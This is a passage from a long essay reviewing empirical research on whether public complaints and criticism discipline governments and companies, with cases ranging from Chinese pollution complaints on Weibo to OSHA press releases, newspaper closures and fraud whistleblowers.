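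The airlines publicly answered just over a fifth of the tweets. They were more likely to answer customers who mentioned a frequent-flier programme or came from a city the airline dominated. Customers who got a reply were also more likely to tweet at the airline again. This fits the idea of a bargain with valuable customers, although Gans and colleagues could not see any help that airlines gave in private.

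Miller (2016), an economist who discussed the study at a US Federal Trade Commission conference, asked whether the complaints had disciplined the airlines or improved their service. The study had measured what makes people complain and whom airlines answer, but not whether later flights left on time. Miller also pointed out that passengers on a cancelled flight may tweet because they need another seat, and that airlines encouraged them to use Twitter for this. Replying to such a tweet is ordinary customer service. Miller also asked whether people in cities dominated by one airline might be quicker to tweet for other reasons, such as their age or education. An airline ran more than half of a city's flights in only about 5% of the airline-city pairs, so much of the result depends on a few cities.

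Miller noted that airlines were no more likely to answer customers with many followers than customers with few. If the airlines had mainly feared bad publicity, we would expect them to have answered customers with large audiences more often. They seem to have cared more about losing the customer who complained, which is a reason to answer complaints whether or not anyone else can read them.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

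An institution whose customers cannot leave may still answer to someone who can punish it. The benefits office answers to the town council, and US federal agencies answer to Congress. Overseers have to learn about faults before they can act, and McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways of finding them. In police-patrol oversight, officials routinely inspect a sample of an agency's work, for example by reading files, visiting offices and holding hearings, whether or not anyone complains. In fire-alarm oversight, officials set up procedures for outsiders to complain, and act when somebody does.

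Critics had accused Congress of neglecting its duty because it did so little patrolling, or checking of agencies on its own initiative. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that legislators had good reason to prefer alarms, which are complaints from the people affected. Patrolling takes up legislators' time, much of it on decisions that have harmed nobody, and misses problems outside the sample they check. Alarms shift most of the work of finding problems to the people who complain, and legislators can take credit for helping them. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) explains that the prospect of an alarm may also deter officials from misbehaving. A year without complaints may therefore mean that an agency is behaving well, or that nobody is able to complain.

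Alarms can detect a fault more reliably than patrols if enough victims complain. Suppose the benefits office makes 10,000 decisions a year and a fault affects 50 of them. Inspectors who check 200 decisions at random, and recognise the fault whenever they see it, have about a 64% chance of finding it. If there are no inspectors but each of the 50 applicants has a 5% chance of complaining to the council, the chance of at least one complaint is about 92%. If each applicant has only a 1% chance of complaining, it falls to about 40%. In this example, alarms do better than patrols when each affected applicant's chance of complaining is above 2%, the share of decisions that inspectors would check.

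Complaint rates vary greatly with the kind of fault. People may not know that a fault has affected them, or may be too ill, frightened or busy to complain. A danger that has not yet hurt anyone has no victims to report it, however serious it might become. Inspectors can look for such faults if someone has told them what to look for.

The people who do complain also have their own interests. Cameron and Gordon call them sentinels and describe a model by Prendergast in which clients complain when an agency refuses them a benefit but not when it pays them one by mistake. Students likewise complain about grades that are too low but not about grades that are too high. A benefits office could therefore avoid complaints by approving doubtful claims. Fire alarms would then make the office fairer to people like Marta but also more wasteful.

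Sentinels can also raise the alarm too often. Cameron and Gordon discuss work by Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec on US appeal courts, where a judge can dissent to alert the Supreme Court that colleagues have departed from its doctrine. If the judge has extreme views and objects to every small departure, the Supreme Court may learn to ignore the dissents, including those about serious departures. In Cameron and Gordon's own model, which concerns elections, candidates have a strong incentive to expose an incumbent's failings. Voters can learn a lot from these accusations, but only if they can check them with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent can call the evidence fake, and voters may ignore it.

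The complaints that alert an institution's overseers come mostly from people who are already organised. A trade association can employ someone to read every draft rule, while an applicant for housing benefit may not know which committee oversees the benefit office. Overcoming Bias' *Capturing The Policy Info Process* argues, about regulation, that politicians and voters seldom look at any one area of policy and learn most of its details from the most organised citizens, who have agendas and do not represent the public.

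Some institutions have few organised groups watching them. Seifter (2018) found that US state agencies are on the whole less transparent than federal ones, and that watchdog groups and the shrinking state-level press follow them less closely. A state legislature that relies on outsiders to raise the alarm may therefore hear little about its own agencies.

Even a well-founded alarm needs someone to respond. Hall and Miler (2008) observe that political scientists have studied the rules legislators use to control agencies much more than individual legislators' decisions to step in. A councillor who hears about the surname box still has to decide whether it is worth an afternoon, and may leave it to a colleague who is also leaving it to someone else.

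### Who pays for criticism

Critics face a similar choice. Suppose the form wrongly rejects 1,000 people a year, and a repair would be worth €300 to each of them. Writing a careful public complaint, with screenshots and a list of other cases, would cost Marta €400 in lost working time. If the complaint raised the chance of a repair by ten percentage points, the expected benefit to all applicants would be €30,000, or 75 times her cost. Marta's own share would be €30, or possibly nothing if a clerk has already approved her claim by hand.

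Economists call something a public good when people can benefit from it without paying, and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. Useful criticism is a public good in this sense. Everyone the form rejects would benefit if it were fixed, whether or not they helped get it fixed, so each of them has a reason to wait for someone else to complain. Cameron and Gordon describe the same problem among voters. Those who make the effort to follow what politicians do provide oversight for everyone else, so too few people may bother.

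This helps explain why organised interests raise most of the alarms. Suppose the form has rejected 200 of a landlord's tenants, and fixing it would bring the landlord €300 in rent for each of them. The same €400 complaint now brings an expected €6,000, so the landlord will write it. The tenants benefit too, because they also want the form fixed. But the landlord has no reason to complain about a fault that makes tenants wait in line for hours, as long as the rent arrives on time.

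Some people criticise even when the effort seems to outweigh what they stand to gain. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman treated voice as a burden, since it takes time, effort and sometimes money. In a later essay on the book, he described situations in which this burden becomes a benefit. People may enjoy taking part in a campaign, for example, and would feel they had missed something if others did all the work. Gans and colleagues allow for such people in their airline study, along with customers who complain to warn others. Journalists get paid for finding faults, and opposition politicians hope to win votes by exposing them. These motives produce criticism that a purely self-interested applicant would never write, but that criticism tends to focus on faults that make a good story or a popular cause.

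Critics can also lose much more than a day's work. A clerk who goes to a newspaper may lose their job, and people who criticise AI companies may be risking their careers in that industry. Such criticism may benefit everyone else just as much, but fewer people will be willing to offer it.

An institution or its overseers can get more criticism by making it easier to give. Hirschman thought that the use of voice would depend partly on the invention of easy and effective ways to communicate complaints, and Gans and colleagues point out that tweeting at an airline takes less effort than writing it a letter. If the benefits office had a complaints page that took Marta ten minutes, which she values at €5, her €30 share would be reason enough to use it. But the office would have to pay somebody to read the complaints, and a lazy monopoly could save that money by leaving them unread.

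## Do public complaints change what governments do?

If officials already know about a fault and are weighing the consequences of ignoring it, a public complaint should be more likely to make them act than a private one. In a study in China that compared the two, public complaints worked much better. Programmes that asked villagers in Indonesia and Uganda to monitor roads, schools and clinics had weaker or less certain results.

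### Pollution complaints in China

China's environment ministry requires the country's largest industrial polluters to run monitors that record emissions every hour. Anyone can look up the readings online and compare them with the legal limits. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) describes a nationwide experiment that used this system and covered 24,620 plants, which produced more than three-quarters of China's industrial emissions. Over a third of the plants had broken a limit in 2019, although local regulators could see the violations as they happened.

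Regulators had reasons to overlook pollution. Staff at two local environmental bureaus told the researchers that politicians who could influence their careers wanted economic growth, and often asked them unofficially not to disrupt production or jobs. But the regulators also knew that a protest about pollution could end their careers.

The researchers randomly assigned one-seventh of the plants to a public group, one-seventh to a control group and the rest to a private group. When a plant in the public group broke a limit, a volunteer posted about it on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and tagged the local regulator. When a plant in the private group did, a volunteer sent the regulator a direct message, used a government website or hotline, or telephoned the plant itself. The core of the message was the same in both groups. Volunteers made no complaints about plants in the control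 group.

The experiment ran from May to December 2020. Monitors can give false alarms, for example when a plant stops production and little air flows past the sensor. Graduate students therefore checked all 12,596 apparent violations, without knowing which group each plant was in, and confirmed 5,366. Volunteers filed 2,941 complaints, at most one a week about any plant, and received 1,161 formal replies.

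On an average day, about 0.94% of the control plants broke a limit. Private complaints reduced this rate by about 24%, and public ones by about 62%. Out of 1,000 plants, roughly nine would break a limit each day with no complaints, seven with private complaints and three or four with public ones. These figures cover every plant in each group, including those that volunteers never had reason to complain about.

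Public complaints also reduced the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' waste gas by 12.2%. They reduced chemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution, by 3.7%, though this estimate is less certain. The effects of private complaints on both were too small to distinguish from chance. Buntaine and colleagues found no increase in missing hours or suspiciously low readings, which would have suggested that plants were tampering with their monitors instead of polluting less.

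### What publicity added

The regulators already had the emissions data, but they may have missed some violations in it. Dialogue Earth's *People power* cites Chao Bo of the environmental group Green Jiangnan as saying that local staff cannot watch the monitoring platform all the time. A private message could therefore help by pointing out a reading that nobody had noticed. But a Weibo post pointed out the same kind of reading, so this cannot explain why public complaints had more than twice the effect of private ones.

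A Weibo post also differs from most private messages because both the regulator and the plant can see it. To test whether this mattered, the researchers had volunteers phone both the regulator and the plant about some violations. Calling both had little more effect than calling only one.

A further test varied only how popular a complaint appeared. The researchers hired a promotion company to add about ten "likes" and "shares" to a randomly chosen half of the Weibo posts, while the other posts received fewer than one on average. Regulators replied to about 16% of the ordinary posts, and promotion raised the chance of a reply by about 40%. It also doubled the average length of the replies and made a documented inspection of the plant nearly 65% more likely. Plants whose first violation drew a promoted post were less likely to break a limit again.

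The added likes came from accounts that a company operated, and they contained no information about pollution. Apparent public interest can therefore move officials even when the evidence stays the same. This helps a critic with a good case, but a firm could also buy likes to send inspectors to its rival. Regulators who respond to likes may neglect a worse polluter that nobody has posted about.

Buntaine and colleagues think the regulators feared that visible discontent would lead to a protest. If so, a public post would raise *q* in the condition for repair, *R* < *V* + *q* × *L*, where *q* is the probability that ignoring the fault has bad consequences. Regulators in the last three years of their five-year terms, when promotion decisions were closer, responded more strongly to public complaints. This fits the explanation, but the evidence is only suggestive because the researchers could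 not assign regulators to different stages of their terms.

Some volunteers also threatened in their private messages to go to higher officials or local newspapers. Neither threat measurably changed how regulators responded, although some of the estimates for the newspaper threat were imprecise. Regulators seem to have worried more about complaints the public could already see than about threats to tell others later. Regulators outside China may react differently, since China's censors allow many complaints about local problems but are much less tolerant of calls to protest.

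### Did other plants pollute more?

Inspectors who spend more time on one plant may have less time for others, so complaints could move pollution around without reducing it. Buntaine and colleagues tested this by varying the share of each city's plants assigned to receive public or private complaints after a violation. The share was 95% in 60% of the cities and 70% in the rest.

Complaints do not seem to have drawn inspectors away from other plants. If they had, the control plants should have broken more limits in cities with more complaints, but their violation rates were about the same as in cities with fewer. Among the plants open to complaints, the violation rate was about 20% lower in the cities with more complaints. Air-quality stations that the plants could not influence also measured about 3.5% less sulphur dioxide in those cities. Both differences are only weakly significant, but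 they also suggest that inspectors were not drawn away. Plants may have concluded that enforcement was getting stricter everywhere, much as US employers seem to take notice when a regulator issues press releases about safety violations at other workplaces.

Filing a complaint took a volunteer less than five minutes. The researchers calculate that public complaints about every violation in China would prevent about 51,000 violations a year if plants responded as they did in the experiment. Plants might not respond the same way at that scale, because regulators may take posts seriously partly because they are uncommon, and could learn to ignore them if dozens arrived each day. The researchers also had no data on what the plants spent to reduce their emissions, so the full cost of the improvement in safety is unknown.

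### Missing money on Indonesian roads

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment that compared government audits with scrutiny by villagers in 608 Indonesian villages. Each village was about to build a road with public money, typically about $8,800. Local officials could steal some of this money by billing for gravel that never arrived or for work that villagers had done unpaid.

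To measure the theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about their wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village said it had spent. Some material is always lost in construction, such as sand that blows off a truck, so Olken's team also built four short test roads to find out how much loss was normal.

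Some villages learned before construction began that government auditors would definitely examine their project. The others faced the usual chance of an audit, about 4%. In the villages that expected an audit, 19.2% of the money was missing, compared with 27.7% in the others.

In a separate part of the experiment, Olken's team gave out hundreds of invitations to the village meetings where officials had to account for their spending. In some villages, people also received anonymous comment forms, and a member of the team read out a summary of the answers at the meeting. The invitations alone raised attendance by about 40%. The share of money that went missing fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, which could have been chance.

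The extra villagers made participants more likely to discuss a problem that might involve corruption. The comment forms made participants more likely to take serious action, such as demanding money back or requesting an audit, but this happened at only about 3% of meetings overall.

Villagers also pursued some kinds of theft more than others. The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials, a much larger part of the budget. Workers at a meeting could demand their own pay, but nobody had the same personal stake in the gravel, because everyone would benefit from a thicker road whether or not they had complained. This is the free-rider problem that Marta faces with the benefits form.

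Local officials could also influence who took part. When schoolchildren took the comment forms home, missing money fell by roughly five to nine percentage points, depending on the measure and method, though some of these estimates could be due to chance. It did not fall when neighbourhood heads handed out the forms. Answers on the forms from neighbourhood heads were more favourable to the project, probably because the heads had given more forms to its supporters.

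The audits combined expert evidence with public exposure, so the experiment does not simply show that inspectors are more effective than the public. The auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. They seldom found enough evidence for a prosecution, so officials had more reason to fear embarrassment or losing votes than criminal charges. The audits had the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years.

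Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the experiment and found that villagers' participation did substantially reduce missing money where no audit was planned. The effect vanished in villages that expected one. They argue that people may monitor less when they can leave it to a credible inspector. On this reading, public scrutiny can partly substitute for an audit but may add little to one.

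The audits reduced the amount of money that went missing, but they also affected who got jobs. Relatives of project heads were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the roads in audited villages than in villages without audits. The auditors did not check for family ties, so officials may have replaced some of the theft with favours to relatives.

### School grants in Ugandan newspapers

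In the mid-1990s, primary schools in Uganda received only about 20% of the grants the government intended for them. Local officials kept much of the rest or used it for politics. From the end of 1997, national newspapers published the amounts and dates of payments to each district, so parents and teachers could find out what their schools should have received. By 2001, schools were getting an average of about 80% of their grants.

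*Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling* (Reinikka and Svensson, 2005) credited the newspaper campaign with much of this change. The story became popular among people who work in international development.

Hubbard (2007), in *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context*, accepted that the losses had fallen dramatically and that information had played a critical role, but argued that the popular story was too simple because it attributed the whole fall to the monthly publication of grants. A comparison of 1995 with 2001 can't separate the effect of publication from the effects of any other changes in the country's schools and finances over those years.

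Reinikka and Svensson made a better comparison, between schools with and without access to newspapers. The two groups had lost similar shares of their grants in the mid-1990s, but by 2001 the schools with newspapers were losing significantly less. Their head teachers also knew more about the grant rules. But nobody assigned newspapers to schools at random. A school that gets a daily paper may also be closer to a town, where a head teacher can more easily visit the district office.

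A later replication, *Information Reduces Corruption and Improves Enrolment (But Not Schooling)*, confirmed that the campaign reduced the theft of grants. It also confirmed a rise in enrolment, but only with an improved measure from Reinikka and Svensson's later work. It did not support their conclusion that the campaign led pupils to learn more. The campaign probably helped schools get their money, but it cannot explain the entire rise from 20% to 80%, and recovering the money did not clearly improve the teaching.

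### Two trials in Ugandan clinics

Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson tested a more ambitious programme in Uganda in 2004. Villagers received a report card on their local clinic, met to discuss it, and then met the staff to agree on what each side would do. Their 2009 paper, *Power to the People*, reported that villagers monitored the clinics more closely, more people used them, care improved and fewer young children died. J-PAL's *Community-Based Monitoring of Primary Healthcare Providers in Uganda* describes the wider research programme, which covered 75 rural dispensaries.

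Donato and Garcia Mosqueira (2018) reanalysed the 2009 study in *Information Improves Provider Behaviour*. They confirmed that staff had changed their behaviour and that more people had used the clinics, but had reservations about other results.

*Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) reports a later, much larger trial that followed the original programme as closely as possible. Across 187 clinics, the trial compared those that received the full programme with those that did not, and it followed 7,288 households near them. On average, 100 people came to each community meeting, and 50 villagers and four staff members came to the joint meeting afterwards. Organisers returned every six months to check progress.

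Twenty months after the programme began, villagers were not monitoring or using their clinics any more than before. Their health had not measurably improved, and no fewer children had died. Patients received slightly better care and were slightly more satisfied with it. Both improvements were between 0.07 and 0.08 of a standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary. Researchers usually call even 0.2 a small effect.

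Raffler and colleagues conclude that the programme influenced staff directly. Seeing their clinic's results, or feeling watched, may have made them try harder without any pressure from villagers. One of the clearest changes was that clinics in the programme were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of key drugs. Staff could have achieved this by ordering on time or by no longer taking drugs to sell privately, a practice that 88% of households considered an important cause of poor service.

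Raffler and colleagues suggest that the first trial had much better results because public health was worse when it began. In Uganda, about 117 of every 1,000 children born in 2004 died before the age of five, compared with 59 in 2014. Across six similar programmes in five countries, clinic use rose only in the three places with the highest child mortality. Persuading people to visit a clinic may save far more lives where few people go than where most already do. Only the 2004 trial reported an increase in pressure from citizens, which the programmes were meant to create.

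### Telling voters about their politicians

Voters can punish poor performance in a way that clinic patients can't, by removing a politician at the next election. *Information, Accountability, and Cumulative Learning* (Dunning and colleagues, 2019) reports coordinated trials in several countries that tested whether they would do so. Researchers told voters how politicians in office had performed, shortly before an election. On average, this changed neither how people voted nor whether they turned out.

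Publishing the information earlier may work better, because it gives politicians time to improve. Reardon's *Strengthening Local Political Accountability Through Information in Uganda* describes a trial by Guy Grossman and Kristin Michelitch that began early in the electoral term. Raffler and colleagues report that politicians performed better when they knew voters would receive information about them, but only in competitive constituencies. Many Ugandan seats are not competitive. In the 2011 local elections, sub-county councillors won by an average of 52 percentage points, and a councillor with that large a lead can survive a bad report.

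### What a complaint needs

The more successful cases suggest that a complaint works best when it identifies a particular fault, reaches someone who can fix it, and worries that person because someone with power over them is watching. These studies differ in many other ways, and none tested all three conditions, so this explanation still needs to be tested.

The Chinese complaints named a plant and a violation that the regulator could check. Officials at the two bureaus said their rules required them to address every complaint unless it was inaccurate or they could not trace it to a source, as often happened with reports of bad smells. Most ordinary complaints are harder to act on. Other citizens filed 271,859 pollution complaints during the experiment, but only 5,478 of them were explicitly about violations by the monitored plants.

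The newspaper figures in Uganda were similarly definite, because head teachers could check whether the money had arrived. The clinic report cards compared a clinic with others in its district but did not show villagers whether the staff were lazy or the government had failed to send supplies, so staff could blame the government, sometimes correctly.

The person who receives the complaint must also be able to do something about it. Almost all the large polluters the Chinese inspectors visited already owned the equipment they needed to meet the limits. They sometimes turned it off to save energy, so they could comply by turning it back on. A Ugandan nurse could not hire another nurse, but could explain a diagnosis more clearly or give a patient some privacy, and both improved slightly.

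The evidence on supervision is mixed. In Uganda, the programme's effect on the quality of care was nearly twice as large where local government officials accepted invitations to the clinic meetings. Unlike the villagers, these officials could discipline staff. But they chose which meetings to attend, and may have gone where staff were already more willing to improve. In China, threatening to tell a regulator's superiors made no measurable difference, perhaps because the regulators cared more about preventing a protest than about any single report.

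The Chinese volunteers who telephoned plants directly did about as well as those who complained privately to regulators. But the plant managers who took these calls still had a regulator nearby who could send inspectors and, after a warning, fine the plant or shut it down. The experiment could not show how those managers would have responded if nobody had held those powers.

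## Does public criticism change corporations?

Critics can hurt a company in more ways than they can hurt a public office, because customers, investors and staff can all leave. So criticism might cost a company money even if no official takes notice. But cases with no official involvement are hard to find, and the best-designed study of companies examines publicity from a regulator.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

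The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace-safety rules in more than half of US states. It has few inspectors, and in 2016 OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces they were responsible for. In May 2009, OSHA told its regional offices to send a press release to local newspapers and trade journals about any fine of at least $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. The releases named the employer and described what the inspectors had found.

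*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the cutoff to compare nearly identical cases. An employer fined $41,000 is probably no more dangerous than one fined $39,000, but is much more likely to end up in the local paper. OSHA never announced the cutoff, so employers had no reason to haggle for a fine just below it. Johnson then looked at inspections over the next three years at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres. Inspectors found an average of 2.3 violations per inspection near employers fined just under the cutoff, and 0.40 fewer near employers fined just over it.

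This difference understates the effect of a press release because the regional offices followed the rule loosely. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. If those extra press releases caused the whole difference, each one prevented about 0.40 ÷ 0.24, or 1.7, violations per inspection. Johnson estimates 1.68, a fall of 73%. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with a fall of only about a fifth.

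The evidence that there was some effect is stronger. In a 2017 draft, Johnson repeated the analysis with arbitrary cutoffs and found no effect. Workplaces in other sectors did not improve either. Before 2009, a fine of $40,000 made a difference only in the two regions that already used that cutoff. Serious accidents also became less common near employers with fines just above the cutoff, so the improvement was not limited to paperwork.

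Johnson also calculated that OSHA would have to carry out 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. He explained the calculation in *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, an article in the trade magazine Safety+Health. Over three years, inspectors typically made about 311 visits to workplaces in the same sector within 31 miles of the publicised employer, and found about 30% fewer violations there. An earlier study had estimated that an inspection leads to 48% fewer violations at the same workplace's next inspection. These rounded figures give 311 × 0.30 ÷ 0.48, or about 194 inspections, close to Johnson's 210.

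The number depends heavily on how far the news spreads. The 2017 draft counted only workplaces within 5 kilometres and put it at 40 inspections. The comparison also favours press releases, because it includes their effect on neighbouring workplaces but counts an inspection's effect only on the workplace inspected. OSHA could not replace inspections with press releases, since it needs inspections to have something to publicise.

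Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told the magazine that too many things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release with an improvement. The cutoff largely answers this objection, because the other influences should be about the same on both sides of it. Johnson's results do not address Foulke's other point, that an employer with a hundred lesser violations might get no press release although it could be more dangerous than an employer with one large fine.

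### What were the employers afraid of?

Johnson attributes the effect to employers' fear of their own workers. In counties where unions were common, a press release led to 1.77 fewer violations per inspection at similar workplaces within 10 kilometres, but it had no detectable effect where unions were rare. The same contrast appeared between states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by letting workers benefit from a union contract without paying for it. Workers can use a frightening news story to demand safer conditions or higher pay if they have a strong union, but otherwise they can do little except quit.

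The effect was about three times as large where the main newspaper served a small area as where it served a large one. Newspapers serving small areas were more likely to print OSHA's press releases.

Employers may instead have been afraid of OSHA. Reading about a neighbour's fine may remind a manager that inspectors could visit, and David Michaels, who ran the agency from 2009 to 2017, told *Safety+Health* that some employers probably wanted to avoid an inspection. Johnson tested whether managers were using the press releases to learn what inspectors looked for. If they were, the kinds of violation described in the releases should have fallen most, but other kinds fell by just as much. This doesn't rule out fear of inspection, because a manager who expects a visit has reason to fix everything. A strong union can call in inspectors as well as bargain, so fear of OSHA could explain part of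 the result, including some of the difference that unions made.

Customers sometimes reacted as well. The Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson works, reports that a flavouring manufacturer lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicised its violations. It also reports that company lawyers told the former head of OSHA that their clients worried more about the press release than the fine.

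Whoever the employers feared, it was a regulator that publicised the hazards. An inspector with a legal right to enter the building had found them, and a newspaper could print the list without doubting its accuracy. A worker who posted the same list online would have had neither advantage. The study is therefore strong evidence that publicity can change employers' behaviour, but much weaker evidence that criticism from just anyone can.

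A government can also stop publicising violations. The first Trump administration dropped the policy, according to *Safety+Health*. In February 2025, Humber (2025) noted in *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price* that the agency had issued no press releases since 16 January. By August 2026, OSHA's *News Releases* page was again announcing large fines, including a proposed $496,000 for a Pennsylvania brick manufacturer.

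### When the local newspaper closes

If the local press helps deter corporate misconduct, companies should behave worse after a newspaper closes. In *When the local newspaper leaves town*, Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022) tested this with 33 closures of US daily newspapers, which affected 1,357 plants, shops and offices of listed companies in 49 counties. They took violations from a database of federal penalties of at least $5,000, covering offences from unsafe machinery to defrauding the government. They compared the change in violations at these sites after a closure with the change over the same period at sites elsewhere in the same state.

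In the three years after a newspaper closed, violations at the affected sites rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. The larger rise in penalties suggests that the offences became more serious as well as slightly more frequent. Both percentages are rough, because they depend partly on how the study handled zeros. Most sites had no violation in most years, so Heese and colleagues added one to every count and penalty before taking logarithms.

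The database also leaves out violations that nobody caught. Reporters sometimes alert regulators to violations, so after a newspaper closure, companies could commit more violations while more of them go undetected. The true increase would then be larger than the measured one.

A more serious worry is that economic decline might both close a town's newspaper and lead its employers to cut corners. Heese and colleagues found that the increase in misconduct was concentrated at sites belonging to large companies and to the companies that local papers had covered most, whereas a weak local economy should have affected less visible companies in the same counties too. The increase was also concentrated in counties that had only one newspaper. Misconduct also rose after closures connected to the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising income from newspapers. These checks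 make decline an unlikely explanation for the whole result, although 33 closures is a small sample.

The result could have been different, because local newspapers have reasons to go easy on local companies, which buy advertisements and employ many of their readers. Heese and colleagues cite research by Shapira and Zingales on the chemical company DuPont, whose local press was reluctant to criticise it over pollution. But some local papers did investigate big employers. The *Rocky Mountain News* in Denver broke the story of fraud at Qwest, which had its headquarters in the city, a year before federal regulators acted. The newspaper closed in 2009. More than a third of US newspapers have disappeared over the past two decades, according to PBS News Hour's *Dozens of rural newspapers shut down in latest disappearance of local journalism*.

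### Who exposes fraud?

Large companies have auditors, and in the United States they also answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. If auditors and the SEC caught most frauds, there would be less need for anyone else to speak up.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds came to light at US companies with assets of more than $750 million between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles on each remaining case to find out who had started the chain of events. It was often someone other than the person who became famous for exposing the fraud. For example, the press called Sherron Watkins, an employee of the energy company Enron, the Enron whistleblower, but they credit the Texas edition of the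 *Wall Street Journal* with exposing the company.

In 64 of the cases, the company's own management revealed the fraud, usually after a change of leadership or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152, and journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each. Auditors exposed about 10% and the SEC only 7%. Financial analysts and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) exposed most of the rest. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements, the journalists' share rose to 24%.

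The people who exposed the most fraud tended to be those who could learn of it easily or gain from revealing it. Employees come across evidence at work. Journalists who broke a fraud story were more likely than their colleagues to move to a better job. Auditors see the accounts but risk losing the client if they report fraud. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way.

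The prospect of a reward made employees much more likely to expose fraud. US law lets people who report fraud against the government keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The rewards could be enormous, but 82% of the employees who gave their names said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. In 45% of the cases, the employee stayed anonymous.

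These figures bear on the claim that public criticism is necessary. Every company in the sample had auditors and a financial regulator, but together they exposed fewer than one in five of the frauds that management had not disclosed itself. However, the count leaves out frauds that an auditor or a board stopped early and frauds that nobody has discovered. The figures also don't show that anyone can expose fraud, since most of the people on the list had inside information or studied companies full-time.

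Once a fraud was public, share prices fell by an average of 20% over about two days. Part of that fall corrects a price that the fraud had inflated, but executives paid in shares still lose heavily.

### A shareholder's press campaign in Russia

Investors can also start the criticism. In Russia around 2000, the people who controlled large companies often enriched themselves at the expense of minority shareholders, for example by issuing themselves cheap new shares. The Hermitage Fund, which owned shares in many of these companies, took its complaints to foreign newspapers.

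*The Corporate Governance Role of the Media* (Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales, 2008) studies what happened to such abuses between 1999 and 2002. The fund's lobbying increased coverage in the British and American press, and that coverage made abuses more likely to be reversed. According to Zingales, one more article in the *Financial Times* or the *Wall Street Journal* raised the probability of a reversal by five percentage points.

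An outrageous abuse will attract more articles and also provoke more resistance, so coverage and resistance could rise together even if newspapers had no influence. The researchers therefore used the list of shares that the Hermitage fund had owned at the beginning of the period. Hermitage complained most about companies it had invested in, so those companies got more coverage for a reason unrelated to how badly they later behaved. The method assumes that the fund's ownership affected the outcome only through the press, which is questionable because a determined shareholder can also go to court or lobby officials in private.

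Like the landlord with 200 tenants, the fund had enough at stake to pay for a campaign that also helped others. Zingales reports that coverage worked only when a company had violated widely accepted norms, and foreign bankers already believed that taking money from shareholders is wrong. A critic who first has to convince readers that a practice is harmful, as critics of a new technology often do, can expect less help from the same number of articles.

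According to Heese and colleagues' summary of the study, the publicity put pressure on Russian regulators as well as on the companies, so the campaign did not depend on embarrassment alone.

### Restaurant grades and boycotts

For years, the standard example of customers disciplining companies was a rule that Los Angeles County introduced in January 1998, requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C where customers could see it. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) compared Los Angeles with the rest of California and found that the grades reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. They also found that inspection scores rose and that a restaurant's revenue became more sensitive to its hygiene. The study seemed to show that publishing the grades changed customers' choices and that this led to better health, and other researchers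 cited it widely. Johnson's 2017 draft listed it first among cases where disclosure had improved quality.

A later study did not support the health result. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital records and added data on illnesses that doctors must report by law. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before grading began. Illness fell as the outbreak faded, which made grading look effective. They ran the same analysis on other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading, and found the same apparent effect.

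Ho and colleagues tested the effect on illness, so customers may still have avoided restaurants with poor grades, and restaurants may even have become cleaner. But inspection scores are a weaker measure of success than hospital admissions, because an inspector who knows the grade will be posted in the window may hesitate to deduct the point that would lower it. The episode is also a reason for caution about cases like the Ugandan school grants, where a reform and an improvement happened at the same time.

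Boycotts test customers' power more directly, because the organisers ask customers to stop buying and announce why. In Hirschman's terms, organisers use voice to coordinate exit. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), the sociologist Brayden King examined boycotts of US companies that major newspapers had reported between 1990 and 2005. Most of the companies conceded nothing. Companies were more likely to concede when the boycott received more media attention or when their reputation had already been declining.

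King concludes that boycotts work mainly by threatening a company's image. They seldom affect sales much, partly because many supporters of a boycott were never customers and others keep buying out of habit. A small group that is good at getting press coverage may therefore achieve more than a large group that shops elsewhere without publicity.

This evidence is weaker than Johnson's because nobody assigned boycotts or headlines at random. Activists choose their targets, and reporters may pay more attention when a company already looks likely to give in. The evidence also leaves out boycotts that no major newspaper covered, which probably fail more often. King measured whether companies made concessions, not whether they kept their promises.

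### Deadlines for fixing software

Security flaws in software are the technology industry's closest parallel to a fault that any outsider can expose. A researcher who finds a flaw is in much the same position as Marta, with evidence that others can check but no authority over the company. Unlike her, security researchers have developed a routine for making companies listen.

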